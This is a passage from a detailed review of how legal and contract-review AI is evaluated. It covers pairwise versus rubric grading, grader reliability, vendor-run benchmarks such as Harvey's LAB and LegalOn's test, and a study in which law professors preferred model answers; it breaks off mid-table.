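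Yang and colleagues offer two explanations for the advantage of comparing in pairs. Comparing two things may be easier than assigning a value to one, and attorneys may recognize qualities that are hard to list in advance. The study can't separate these explanations, partly because attorneys who compared answers also used their own standards, while those who scored them had to use Harvey's. A third group could have given each answer an overall mark without a rubric. If those marks had recovered the order well, the problem would lie in the criteria rather than in judging one answer at a time.

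Agreement between attorneys doesn't settle the matter either. When two attorneys scored the same answer with a rubric, their reliability was 0.442, which Yang and colleagues call moderate. There is no comparable figure for pairs because every answer had 50 versions, so two attorneys almost never compared the same pair. Attorneys who compared different answers from the same two levels agreed on which level was better 55.3 percent of the time. That is close to the 55.7 percent expected from independent judges who are each right 66.9 percent of the time (0.669² + 0.331² = 0.557).

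### Length and the intended order

Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3 percent of the pairs, much more often than the attorneys did.

Yang and colleagues investigated this in a follow-up. Twelve of the attorneys judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the excellent answer unchanged and a new version of the other answer that was longer than it. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent. To separate length from everything else, the researchers assumed that reversing the lengths reverses only the effect of length:

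win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else. Solving the equations gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q. If the answers were equally long, the win rate would therefore be 57.0 percent, slightly above the rubric's 54.2 percent in the main study.

The comparison is rough. The interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, and the follow-up left out pairs of good and intermediate answers. Preferring longer answers is not always a bias, since a longer answer may cover an exception that a shorter one misses, and the longer rewrites may have been better than the originals. The researchers also did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, and doing so might have lowered its win rate too.

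The time the attorneys spent suggests that many of them skimmed, and a lawyer who skims a report on a contract can easily miss that it cites the wrong clause. In half of the comparisons, one answer was at least 595 words longer than the other. At a typical speed of 240 words a minute, reading the extra words alone would take two and a half minutes, longer than the median judgment. However, each answer came up in two comparisons, so an attorney could have read it carefully the first time and decided quickly the second.

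The intended order also may not always have matched the real order of quality. Attorneys with up to seven years' experience chose the answer from the higher level about 74 percent of the time, while those with at least 20 years did so only 56 percent of the time. Either the most senior attorneys were the worst judges, or their standard for an excellent answer differed from the one in the prompts. The most senior group had only seven attorneys, so the pattern may not hold in a larger group.

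GPT-5.4 also scored the answers with the rubrics. On average, it gave intermediate answers 9.4 points and deducted 1.9. It gave excellent answers 10.3 points but deducted 3.0, which left them with a slightly lower total. If those deductions were correct, the excellent answers, which were longer, contained more useful material but also more mistakes, and ranking them lower was correct. Removing the deductions from the attorneys' own scores made little difference.

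### Objections from a defender of rubrics

Nagl calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics for deciding which answer is better, but doubts that JudgmentBench settles the question. Nagl works on model judges that use rubrics and acknowledges that this may bias the review toward them.

One objection is that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, so an attorney rarely had to choose between a thorough but imprecise answer and a precise but incomplete one. Attorneys often face that choice with actual contract reports. One report might flag the short liability cap in clause 9.2 but miss that clause 9.3 refers to the wrong clause, while another does the opposite. Nagl argues that real answers differ in which issues they cover, and that rubrics capture exactly this difference.

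The November version of *JudgmentBench* includes a partial reply. Yang and colleagues generated answers with mixed profiles, such as excellent precision with intermediate completeness, and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs. They weighted the six qualities equally to decide which answer should win. That answer won 58 percent of the time with pairwise choices and 45 percent with rubrics, a gap similar to the one for the original answers. However, no attorneys judged the mixed answers, and a buyer who needs to know about every liability clause would probably give completeness more weight than the other qualities.

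Nagl also objects that nobody had validated the rubrics against answers that lawyers had already graded. JudgmentBench may therefore have shown that Harvey's 30 rubrics rank answers poorly, not that rubrics in general do. In the talk, Yang replies that experts wrote the rubrics, but concedes that a full test would compare the pairwise method with the best possible rubrics.

Rubrics seem to make graders more consistent. In a study of a German mock exam that Nagl reviews, the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 with one. That supports using rubrics where equal treatment matters, but graders who agree more closely haven't necessarily ranked the answers better.

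### What a preference leaves out

A pairwise comparison records which report a lawyer preferred, but not why. The attorneys in JudgmentBench could add comments but didn't have to. A developer who learns only that lawyers preferred a rival's report 60 percent of the time doesn't know whether to improve the findings, the citations or the layout.

Preferences also can't reveal a clause that both reports missed. If neither report mentions the wrong reference in clause 9.3, the attorney still has to pick one, and the result looks the same as a choice between two complete reports. With a rubric that includes that error, both would lose a point. Harvey also calculates a separate source score for points that a reader would need a citation to verify, so a buyer of the software can see whether its answers are traceable.

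Preferences also don't provide a pass mark. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the differences between strengths matter, so adding the same number to every strength leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Five dangerous reports could therefore have the same strengths as five excellent ones. A company that needs to know whether a report is safe to rely on must compare it with a fixed standard. In some benchmarks, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion.

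Yang and colleagues accept most of this. They recommend comparing in pairs as the default for legal evaluations and using rubrics when someone needs a diagnosis. In the talk, Yang goes further and advises law firms choosing between AI tools to collect their lawyers' preferences instead of scoring outputs against a playbook. For contract review, that advice goes beyond the evidence, because JudgmentBench didn't test playbook checks. If the checkpoint is "payment falls due within 45 days", an answer key can show which tool is right, and lawyers' preferences would only add noise. Once the verdicts are correct, preferences are more useful for judging the rest of the report, such as which risks it puts first and whether its advice suits the client.

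*LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026), another legal benchmark, ranks answers by the preferences of several attorneys. Guha argues that much legal work is better or worse, not right or wrong, and that experts may reasonably disagree about which work is better. The benchmark could support a separate ranking of models for each attorney.

A study can also combine the two methods by giving people criteria to consider while they compare answers. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) did this for 1,331 pairs of legal answers. In a blind check of 5 percent of the pairs, human agreement was around 80 percent, which is a kappa of about 0.60 if each answer in a pair is equally likely to win. But the benchmark kept only pairs that had passed verification, which may have removed some close calls. Nagl reports that, on US law exams, a model judge that used the professor's rubric to compare answers did about as well as one that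 scored them separately.

### One professor or seventeen

Law exams provide older evidence on how far to trust a single expert. Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, put the same one-hour question into contracts exams at 16 law schools. Each school contributed five answers, and the professors graded all 80 on a five-point scale. According to Nagl, there were 17 professors, and they had no scoring guide.

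The intraclass correlation was 0.58. This is roughly the share of the variation in grades that came from differences between the answers and not from the graders. For the average of all the professors' grades, reliability was 0.96. The formula that links Cronbach's alpha to the number of reviewers also links these two figures:

17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 0.96

By the same formula, the average of three professors would have a reliability of 0.81, and that of five would have 0.87. An answer key from the whole panel would therefore be much better than one from a single professor, although both could be called "expert judgment". Klein and Hart took 0.58 as a sign of high agreement, whereas Nagl cites it as evidence that graders disagree.

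A more recent German study supports the same conclusion. Fifteen or 16 people graded each of 15 answers from a mock exam. They had a model solution but no point scheme. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average.

Averaging grades removes graders' individual quirks but not the ones they share. The professors' average grades had a correlation of 0.56 with the length of the answer and 0.25 with the quality of the handwriting. Two people without legal training also graded the answers, and their average had a correlation of 0.63 with the professors'. Someone who knew no contract law could therefore see part of what earned a high grade. The grades could still be right, since students who knew more probably wrote longer and clearer answers.

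Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, examined 79 answers to a common contracts question. High grades correlated with the use of legal jargon, but also with writing about major issues instead of minor ones and with arguing both sides while pressing for a conclusion. Students who know the law tend to know its vocabulary, so the jargon itself may not have raised the grades.

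Nagl also cites research showing that graders are drawn toward a grade they have already seen. If the second grader sees the first grade, the two agree more closely, but the second grade is weaker evidence that the first was right.

### From exams to contracts

Nagl doesn't claim that findings about exams apply to legal practice. The advantage of a panel probably applies, because it follows from averaging separate judgments, and the attorneys in JudgmentBench showed it too. The 0.58 figure is less likely to apply. Students' answers range from excellent to very poor, which makes them easier to tell apart than reports from five good models. But many checkpoints are more clear-cut than an essay question, so lawyers should agree more often on whether a contract meets them than on how good a report is overall.

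The effect of length seems the most likely to carry over to judging contract review by language models, since JudgmentBench found signs of it among practicing attorneys on work that included contracts. Handwriting no longer matters, since the models' reports are typed. Jargon may matter differently, because language models use legal vocabulary fluently whether or not their analysis is sound. If lawyers have learned to take that vocabulary as a sign of competence, they may trust a weak report too much. None of the studies that Nagl reviews tested this.

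A lawyer who opens a report that already labels clause 9.2 "low risk" may be slower to call it serious. Similarly, a senior lawyer who settles a dispute between two juniors may lean toward the verdict listed first. Researchers can reduce this effect by having experts record their own verdicts before they see anyone else's, including the model's.

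## Benchmarks built by companies that sell contract review

Even when experts record their verdicts before seeing the model's, someone has to decide who was right where the two differ. Harvey, which supplied the tasks and rubrics for JudgmentBench, also runs its own benchmarks, and its staff make this decision in one of them. Harvey sells contract-review software, so it has an interest in the outcome. But it also has staff lawyers, customers who can describe their work, and the money to keep a test up to date, which most academic researchers lack.

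### How Harvey makes and revises an answer key

*Contract Intelligence* (de la Roche, 2025) presents a benchmark with more than 4,000 data points, each based on a closed question about a contract. The number of questions varies by contract type, from 22 for side letters, which give one investor in a fund special terms, to 37 for limited partnership agreements. Some answers, such as the partnership's name, appear word for word in the contract. Others require the reader to interpret one term or connect several terms from different places.

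Harvey makes the answer key in these steps:

1. Harvey's lawyers and customers choose the types of contract and the questions, and Harvey collects varied examples of each type.
2. Transactional lawyers whom Harvey hires on contract answer the questions. Harvey's product, called Review tables, answers them separately.
3. Harvey compares the two sets of answers. Where they differ, its own legal researchers, who have experience with such deals, decide which is right.
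4. The researchers also check a sample of the answers on which the lawyers and the product agreed, in case both misread the contract.
5. Harvey scores the lawyers and the product against the resulting key.
6. When Harvey tests a later version of the product, a program compares its answers with the key. The researchers review a sample of the matches and mismatches, and correct the key if it turns out to be wrong.

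This resembles how Lincoln and colleagues had a senior lawyer settle disputes between two others, except that the product replaces one of the lawyers. It saves a lot of expert time. Suppose a lawyer and the product each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 180 questions and agree on 820, including 10 that both get wrong. Researchers who read every disputed question and a tenth of the agreed answers read 262 in total. If they settle 90 percent of the disputes correctly, 18 disputed answers and about 9 shared mistakes remain wrong, so the answer key is right 97.3 percent of the time.

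Shared misreadings are harder to catch. If the lawyer and the product made the same mistake on another 50 questions, a one-in-ten sample would include only about 5 of them.

### Lawyers, models and both together

The lawyers and the product had about the same overall score. Lawyers who worked with the product did best, routinely beating both the lawyers alone and the product alone by 5 percent or more, depending on how complex the contracts were. In an earlier Harvey test, models without special adaptation found only 65 to 70 percent of the valid deal points.

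A gain of 5 percent can be large. If the lawyers and the product were each right 90 percent of the time, a gain of five percentage points would halve the mistakes. The gain is plausible because, by de la Roche's account, people and models make different kinds of mistakes. Lawyers made one-off slips, such as swapping buyer and seller or missing a key phrase. Models' mistakes were more predictable. For example, when a side letter referred to terms in the main agreement, models sometimes guessed those terms, while the lawyers noted that the information was missing.

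Models could also be too literal. When a lease required consent to an assignment, a model might answer that it required both consent and notice, on the grounds that a tenant has to give notice to ask for consent. De la Roche calls such answers technically correct but sides with the lawyers, who answered only "consent". The answer key therefore reflects a judgment about how much detail a user wants, as well as facts about the lease.

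### What a revised key gains and risks

Answer keys need revision because they can contain errors, as CUAD's appears to. A company that never corrected its key would mark some of its product's correct answers wrong, and might train the product to repeat the lawyers' mistakes.

Harvey's researchers settle disputes about Harvey's product after seeing its answers, which could distort the scores even if the researchers are honest and accurate overall. In the example with 1,000 questions, the product is right in 90 of the 180 disputes and the lawyer in the other 90. If the researchers' mistakes fall equally on both sides, the product and the lawyer each score 91 percent. But suppose the researchers accept all 90 of the product's correct answers and also 18 of its 90 wrong ones, perhaps because it explains them well. They still settle 90 percent of the disputes correctly, but the product scores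 92.8 percent and the lawyer 89.2 percent, although the two are equally good.

Nothing in Harvey's results shows that this happened. The near tie and the ruling on consent suggest that its researchers sometimes decide against the product. Still, de la Roche doesn't mention hiding the source of each answer from the researchers, which would be an easy precaution.

Later revisions to the answer key could give Harvey a subtler advantage. The researchers find errors in the key partly by looking at where Harvey's latest system disagrees with it. A competitor's system would disagree in other places and might be right there, but nobody would correct the key unless Harvey reviewed those answers too. A fair comparison would check every system's disagreements with the key in the same way and rescore all the systems after each correction. This matters little to Harvey's engineers, who mainly want to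 know whether a new version is better than the last, but much more to a customer comparing Harvey with another seller.

### The Legal Agent Benchmark

In May 2026 Harvey released the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which tests agents, meaning models that work through a long task on their own with tools such as file search. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks from 24 areas of law, with more than 75,000 yes-or-no criteria, or about 60 per task.

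One task concerns the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million. A partner asks for a memo on the change-of-control provisions in the company's contracts. The agent gets eight important contracts, mixed in with other documents that may be irrelevant. The rubric has 57 criteria for nine planted issues. The criteria cover the facts, the severity of each problem, the money at stake and the recommended action. For example, the agent must point out that one exclusive licence stops being exclusive after a takeover.

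An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Harvey calls this all-pass grading. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that identifies only eight of ten risks is materially incomplete, "not 80% useful", because the missing risks could change the deal's economics or surface after it closes.

In June, *Extending Harvey’s Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) added 500 tasks in drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts. In one task, the other side has returned a services agreement with new demands. The agent also has the earlier drafts, emails recording agreed concessions, and a playbook that sets out which positions are allowed and which need approval. It should accept the liability caps the parties have converged on, keep negotiating the credits for poor service, reject a right to terminate after a single bad month, and refer the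 choice of governing law to a person. It must produce a redline (a marked-up draft) for the other side and an internal list of open issues.

The agent must do more than find clauses or check them against a playbook. The file records what the client wants and what it has already conceded, so an expert can write criteria for client-specific advice without guessing. The rubric also covers edits the agent should not make, such as reopening a point both sides have settled.

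### Scores under the all-pass rule

Harvey first published scores in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 passed 7.1 percent of the tasks, GPT-5.5 2.1 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.8 percent. In June, Harvey (2026) reported 13.3 percent for Claude Fable 5, a record at the time. In July, Harvey (2026) reported 2.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 92.7 percent on BigLaw Bench, the company's older test, which gives partial credit. The newer benchmark's all-pass rule and longer tasks probably account for most of the gap.

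Harvey refers readers to two outside testers for full results on newer models. Both use 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Gemini 4 Argon came first on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on November 19, passing 27.1 percent of tasks and meeting 96.3 percent of criteria. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit for a task if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead the reader on a substantive point. The table shows six models that appear on both benchmarks.

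| Model | Tasks passed, Vals AI | Tasks passed, Artificial Analysis | Criteria met, Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 95.1% | 0.89 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 91.2% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

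GPT-6.2 Astra ranks fifth of the six on one scoreboard and first on the other. The testers use different model judges and software, but the hallucination check probably explains much of the difference in rank. A rubric lists what a report should contain, and its author can't foresee every false statement a model might add. A memo on clause 9.2 could meet every criterion about the liability cap and still contain an invented insurance requirement. Even the strictest pass mark wouldn't catch that error, because no criterion covers it.

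These scoreboards cover legal work in general, and the contracting tasks had no public leaderboard when Harvey announced its own model, Tenet, in August 2026. Harvey built Tenet by training Kimi K3, an open model, on about 1,750 tasks with the same structure as LAB's. It reported that Tenet had the best results of any model on the contracting tasks and passed 20 percent more of them than Kimi K3, a gain of two percentage points. That implies the pass rate rose from about 10 to 12 percent. The test had only 50 tasks, so the gain is one task, and the margin of error for a 12 percent pass rate is about nine points either way.

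Harvey wrote the contracting tasks, trained Tenet and ran the test, so this result needs outside confirmation more than most. Tenet's gain on the main benchmark was larger, at nine points. It also improved on tests written by other companies, which suggests that it learned more than how to answer Harvey's style of question.

### Why 95 percent of the criteria is rarely enough

Suppose a task has n criteria and a model meets each one with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

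probability of passing = pⁿ

Harvey says that Tenet tasks have an average of 50 criteria. On a task with 50 criteria, a model with an independent 95 percent chance of meeting each one will typically miss two or three. It will pass, which requires meeting all 50, only 7.7 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077).

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
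| 95% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 99.8% | 90.5% |

Gemini 4 Argon's 96.3 percent would give a pass rate of about 15 percent by this formula, but the model passed 27 percent of tasks. Misses tend to cluster in the hardest tasks rather than occur independently, so more of the other tasks have none. Tasks also differ in length, and those with few criteria are easier to pass.

The formula also shows how small improvements can look large. Raising p from 95.5 to 96.7 percent increases the pass rate from 10 to about 19 percent. A seller could truthfully advertise this as completing almost twice as many tasks, or as meeting 1.2 percentage points more of the criteria.

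Grading mistakes also matter more. If a model judge wrongly fails 1 percent of the criteria at random, a flawless answer to a task with 50 criteria passes only 60.5 percent of the time. Averaging the pass rates of two such judges, as Harvey's procedure does, does not change the expected rate.

Errors in the rubrics have a similar effect. Before the current version of the Vals AI scoreboard, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could meet. In 120 tasks of average length, these would have been about 0.3 percent of the criteria, so they would hardly have changed a score with partial credit. Under the all-pass rule, though, one impossible criterion makes its task impossible to pass. If each of the 17 was in a different task, 14 percent of the tasks would have been impossible to pass. Vals AI also found and fixed a bug that hid tracked changes from the judges, so they couldn't see what an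 agent had inserted or deleted.

### When one missed point should fail a review

The all-pass rule makes most sense when nobody will check the work. A reader can't tell from a report which risk is missing, so a lawyer who suspects a gap has to go back to the contracts, and the report then saves little time. Suppose a review of the services contract finds every problem except an error in clause 9.3, which refers to insurance instead of confidentiality. If the buyer signs and its secrets leak, the supplier owes at most three months' fees, and the review's other findings don't make up for that.

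But LAB's criteria also include severity ratings and formatting. A report can explain the inadequate liability cap and propose a better one, yet fail under the all-pass rule because it puts the proposal under the wrong heading, which a partner could fix in a minute.

A more reasonable rule would fail a review only for missing a point that could change whether the client signs, or on what terms, and whose absence the reader would be unlikely to notice. Experts could mark such criteria as critical in advance, require all of them, and give partial credit for the rest. With 12 critical criteria out of 50, a model that meets each with probability 0.95 would pass 54 percent of the time, compared with 7.7 percent if all 50 were required. Which criteria are critical depends on the client. Harvey's contracting tasks include playbooks and emails, which give the task writers much of the information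 they would need to decide.

Harvey used partial credit to train Tenet. It rewarded the share of criteria met and the number of legal issues solved, and added a bonus for perfect work.

The scoreboards also don't compare the models with human lawyers. An associate with a 98 percent chance of meeting each of 50 criteria would meet all 50 and pass only 36 percent of the time, and partners routinely correct associates' drafts. Grupen and colleagues conclude that the best models can't yet deliver complete legal work. That describes the scores fairly, but a 27 percent pass rate doesn't show whether an associate would do better.

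Low scores for general models also suit a company that sells products built on them. Grupen and colleagues concluded from the first results that no single model is enough and that the strongest systems will combine several. However, Harvey has published LAB's 1,250 tasks and rubrics, so critics can check whether the criteria are reasonable, and it lets outsiders run the private tasks.

### LegalOn's product against eleven models

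LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) compares reviews in pairs, and one review in each pair is from LegalOn's own product. The benchmark tests that product against 11 models on 21 checkpoints, which LegalOn calls guidelines. One guideline requires a clinical trial agreement to give the sponsor at least 30 days to read a manuscript before publication. Another requires each statement of work to be fully executed and to incorporate the main agreement's terms.

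A model judge compared the two reviews without knowing which system had written them, and chose the one that was more accurate, complete and useful. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A system won only if the judge preferred it both times, and otherwise the result was a tie. There were 3,282 comparisons. LegalOn finished first, 87 points ahead of the nearest model on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On that scale:

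P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is A's lead in points. With a lead of 87, LegalOn should win about 62 percent of the time. With a lead of 400, roughly its margin over the best GPT model in the test, it should win 91 percent of the time.

If the judge favors whichever review comes first, reversing the order turns those verdicts into ties. Hiding the names prevents the judge from favoring a brand it recognizes, and using a judge that wasn't among the tested models should reduce favoritism toward its own work. Many academic studies do less to prevent these biases.

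LegalOn's test didn't compare the products on equal terms. The general models received the whole contract and all the guidelines and had to answer in a single pass, while LegalOn's product ran a separate check for each guideline. A customer could do the same with Claude or Gemini by asking about one guideline at a time. LegalOn defends the single pass as the way most in-house teams work. That may be so, but the test then compares both the products and the way they were used, so it can't show how much of LegalOn's lead comes from its legal training or content.

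In *LegalOn 2026 Contract Review Benchmark*, a revised version of the page, Melli (2026), LegalOn's vice president of AI, largely accepts this. The May version blamed the general models' failures on "how they are designed to work". Melli now writes that the failures come from how people deploy the models, not from a lack of intelligence, and that LegalOn's product uses the same class of model. The benchmark therefore still lacks a test of a general model given one request per guideline. Such requests could run in parallel, which is also how LegalOn finished a review in 2.3 seconds while Claude Opus 4.6 took 40.4.

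Checking each guideline separately may also have influenced the judge by producing longer answers. A review of one guideline has room for longer quotations and fuller reasoning than an answer that shares a reply with 20 others. Model judges tend to favor long answers, and hiding the names or reversing the order doesn't remove that preference.

LegalOn also draws conclusions about errors from a test of preferences, writing that general models "fail at rates that should concern any legal team". A general model can lose a comparison without making a mistake. If both reviews correctly report that a contract gives the sponsor only 20 days, the judge may still prefer LegalOn's because it quotes the clause. Each guideline calls for a verdict of "met" or "unmet", so LegalOn could have had lawyers write an answer key and reported how often each system was right.

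LegalOn reports that legal experts checked a sample of the judge's verdicts and found them strongly aligned with professional standards. This is useful evidence that the judge's preferences are sensible, though experts who see a verdict before giving their own may lean toward it. The check does not show whether the guidelines were selected fairly or whether the procedure suited both sides.

One of LegalOn's examples is also inconsistent about which party the review is for. The guideline requires a lease to give the tenant an unconditional right to transfer it without consent, which a tenant would want. LegalOn then warns that if a review wrongly passes the lease, "your tenant" may be able to transfer it without consent. That would worry a landlord, and it is the wrong consequence, because under a lease that fails the guideline the tenant would need consent.

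The results for single guidelines are based on little data. If LegalOn spread the comparisons evenly, there were only about 14 for each model on each guideline. LegalOn reports winning 79 percent of its comparisons with the best general model on this lease guideline, which could mean 11 wins out of 14.

LegalOn calls its evaluation the most robust and current public benchmark for contract review. The OpenAI models it names are GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, although Harvey's scores from the same month already included GPT-5.5. Other sellers publish favorable tests too. Ivo, for example, reports that its product and a human reviewer scored nearly the same.

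### Who should hold the tests and the keys

*There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose authors are mostly at Stanford, treats these problems as institutional. It argues that whoever runs a benchmark has to choose the tasks, samples, procedure, measures and systems, and decide how much to publish, and that a seller can make every one of these choices in its own favor without falsifying anything.

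The accuracy a company reports depends on the questions it chooses. An academic study found false statements in 33 percent of answers from a Thomson Reuters research tool, and the company replied that its internal tests showed an error rate of about 10 percent. Without seeing the company's questions, outsiders can't tell whether they were easier than the study's. Another seller, Paxton AI, advertised accuracy above 94 percent on questions so easy that simple word-counting programs get nearly perfect scores.

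No other group is an obvious replacement. The table summarizes the paper's assessment.

| Who runs the test | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Money and technical skill | They profit from a good result |
| Law firms and other buyers | They know the work and have real documents | They compete, so they have reason to keep results private |
| Academics | Rigorous methods and no product to sell | Little money, and limited access to the tools and to confidential contracts |
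| Public bodies | A duty to represent everyone | Few technical staff and little funding |

Guha and colleagues propose three arrangements, depending on the budget. With ample money, an independent body would run the whole test and repeat it regularly. This would follow the example of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has tested face recognition since 1994. Companies submit their systems, and the institute tests them on private data, so sellers can't train on the questions.

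With less money, a consortium would divide the work. Public bodies would take the lead in choosing tasks, academics would set the procedures, law firms would provide funds and legal expertise, and sellers would give technical help. But large firms would steer the test toward their own work, and might demand to see the results first. With very little money, a funder would pay for narrow benchmarks where information is most needed.

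Outsiders already run LAB's private tasks, which is part of the first arrangement. But Harvey wrote those tasks and their criteria, decides which criteria to remove, and worked with Artificial Analysis on the new scoring. It also competes on the test with Tenet. Independent testing protects against selective reporting, but the rubric can still reflect the seller's idea of good work.

According to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025), an earlier Vals AI study reported how four sellers' tools, including Harvey's, and a control group of lawyers performed on the same tasks, which were derived from the work of large law firms. No seller had written the test.

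Formally independent evaluators can also have ties to the industry. Harvey let Mercor, a company that makes benchmarks, test Tenet on 100 private legal tasks without disclosing them. Keeping the tasks private was right, but Mercor had also helped build the expert data on which Harvey trained Tenet. Academics have ties as well. The paper discloses that Guha has consulted for two companies in the field and that another author advises several businesses related to language models.

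A contract-review benchmark could combine the best features of these arrangements. An outside body would hold the contracts and the answer key, and any seller could challenge the key. Lawyers would rule on each challenge without knowing which system gave the disputed answer, and every system would get a new score after a correction. Strong models would still expose errors in the key, which is the main benefit of Harvey's method, but no single seller would decide which errors count. The body would also have to publish some of its questions and retire them, because outsiders can't find criteria that are impossible to meet in a test they never see.

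Such a body would need steady funding. If money is short, Guha and colleagues would give priority to tools for people who can't afford a lawyer, partly because companies can do some testing themselves. At the rates in the Onit study, a company could have three senior lawyers each review 30 of its own contracts for about $6,800 in total, and keep the answer key private. A tenant who asks a chatbot about a lease has no comparable way to test it.

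## When experts prefer the model's answer: the Stanford contracts study

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test in which sixteen US professors of contract law chose a model's answer over a colleague's about three times in four. Benchmark reference answers usually come from experts, on the assumption that an expert's answer is at least as good as a model's, but that assumption did not hold in this test.

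The task was teaching contract law. The professors answered the kind of questions first-year students ask after class, without a client, playbook or contract, so the results can't show that a model reviews contracts better than a lawyer does. They still matter here because many legal benchmarks score a model by how closely its answer resembles an expert's.

### Sixteen professors and two models

The professors taught at 14 law schools and used the same casebook. Each submitted eight questions with sample answers, and the researchers chose 40. Ten were about what a case or statute provides, ten about how a doctrine works, ten about how the law applies to invented facts, and ten about why a rule exists. In one question, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then revokes the promise through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there. The student asks whether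 the winner can still claim the prize.

Each professor then answered ten questions that other professors had written. They were told to spend no more than three minutes on each and to avoid research. The same questions went to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading models in August 2025, and to NotebookLM, a Google product that largely runs on the same model but could also search the casebook.

Finally, the professors acted as judges in 2,918 comparisons. Each comparison showed two anonymous answers, either from a professor and a model or from two different models. The judge had to pick the answer they would rather give a student, with no ties allowed, and could flag either answer as harmful to learning. Nobody judged their own answers.

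The professors had no product to sell, and some may have hoped their own side would win. They appear to be co-authors of the paper, which lists 16 authors from 14 schools other than Stanford. They also volunteered from a pool of 60, so they may have been more open to AI than their colleagues.

| | Win rate | Flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.92% | 3.41% |
| NotebookLM | 74.75% | 3.64% |
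| Professors, overall | 24.67% | 12.06% |
| Professors, lowest to highest | 2.96% to 51.15% | 1.00% to 39.75% |

The win rates include only comparisons between a professor's answer and a model's. The two models together won 75.33 percent of these, and judges flagged 3.53 percent of the models' answers as harmful. The models' lead was about the same for all four kinds of question.

The best professor, however, won 51.15 percent of the time, effectively a tie. Even if every comparison had included a professor's answer, each professor would have averaged only about 182 comparisons, too few to distinguish 51 percent from 50. In a Bradley-Terry ranking, this professor came between Gemini and NotebookLM.

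The rate of harmful answers also varied widely among the professors. One professor's rate was 39.75 percent, while the others averaged roughly 10 percent. The lowest rate among the professors was below that of either model. Judges flagged any answer they thought would hinder a student, so these are not error rates, and Salinas and colleagues don't report how many flagged answers misstated the law.

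### Did the judges share a standard?

All 16 judges preferred the models' answers, each choosing them at least 56 percent of the time. Professors whose own answers did well were about as likely as the others to choose a model's answer, so the preference did not come only from weak teachers who missed the faults in those answers.

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors were applying a shared professional standard. Their main evidence comes from cases in which several judges saw the same two answers, one by Gemini and one by a professor. Any two judges agreed about 77 percent of the time on the questions about why a rule exists, 68 percent on cases and statutes, and 65 percent on the other two kinds. The paper compares this agreement with the minimum that Gemini's win rate implies:

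observed agreement = 1 − 2c(K − c) / (K(K − 1))

minimum agreement = |1 − 2c/K|

K is the number of judges who saw the two answers, and c is the number who chose Gemini's. Observed agreement was usually well above the minimum, and Salinas and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges shared a standard.

But observed agreement can never fall below this minimum. Suppose ten judges toss coins and split five to five. The first formula gives 0.44 and the second gives 0, so judges who choose at random would pass the test.

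A fairer baseline is how often two judges would agree if they decided independently and each chose Gemini 75.92 percent of the time, which is 63.4 percent (0.7592² + 0.2408²). The 65 percent agreement is barely more than this shared preference for Gemini would produce, and only the 77 percent agreement is clearly higher. Oddly, the 77 percent is for the policy questions, which seldom have a settled answer.

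The differences between professors are better evidence that the judges agreed to some extent about whose answers were good. If the judges had shared only a preference for the models, every professor would have won about a quarter of the time, but the professors' win rates ranged from 3 to 51 percent. Judges also tended to favor the professors whom other judges rated highly. This agreement could still come from a shared taste for something superficial, such as length.

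### Length, fluency and completeness

Expert graders often prefer longer answers, as JudgmentBench and the law-exam studies found. Salinas and colleagues tried to limit this effect by telling the models to write 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90, and up to 155 if the question required it. They took these figures from the sample answers the professors had submitted with their questions. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, this matched the models' answers to the human ones in length and structure.

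The lengths were imperfectly matched, since a quarter of the professors' sample answers had fewer than 50 words, the bottom of the models' range. The paper doesn't give the average lengths of the answers being compared. The time limit also favored the models, since typing 90 words at 40 words a minute takes more than two minutes and leaves the professor less than a minute to think.

To check what else might have swayed the judges, the researchers measured seven features of each answer's wording and estimated how each was related to winning. Three were clearly related. For each of these, the table shows how often an answer would win if it scored one standard deviation higher on that feature than an otherwise similar answer.

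| Feature | Coefficient | Implied chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
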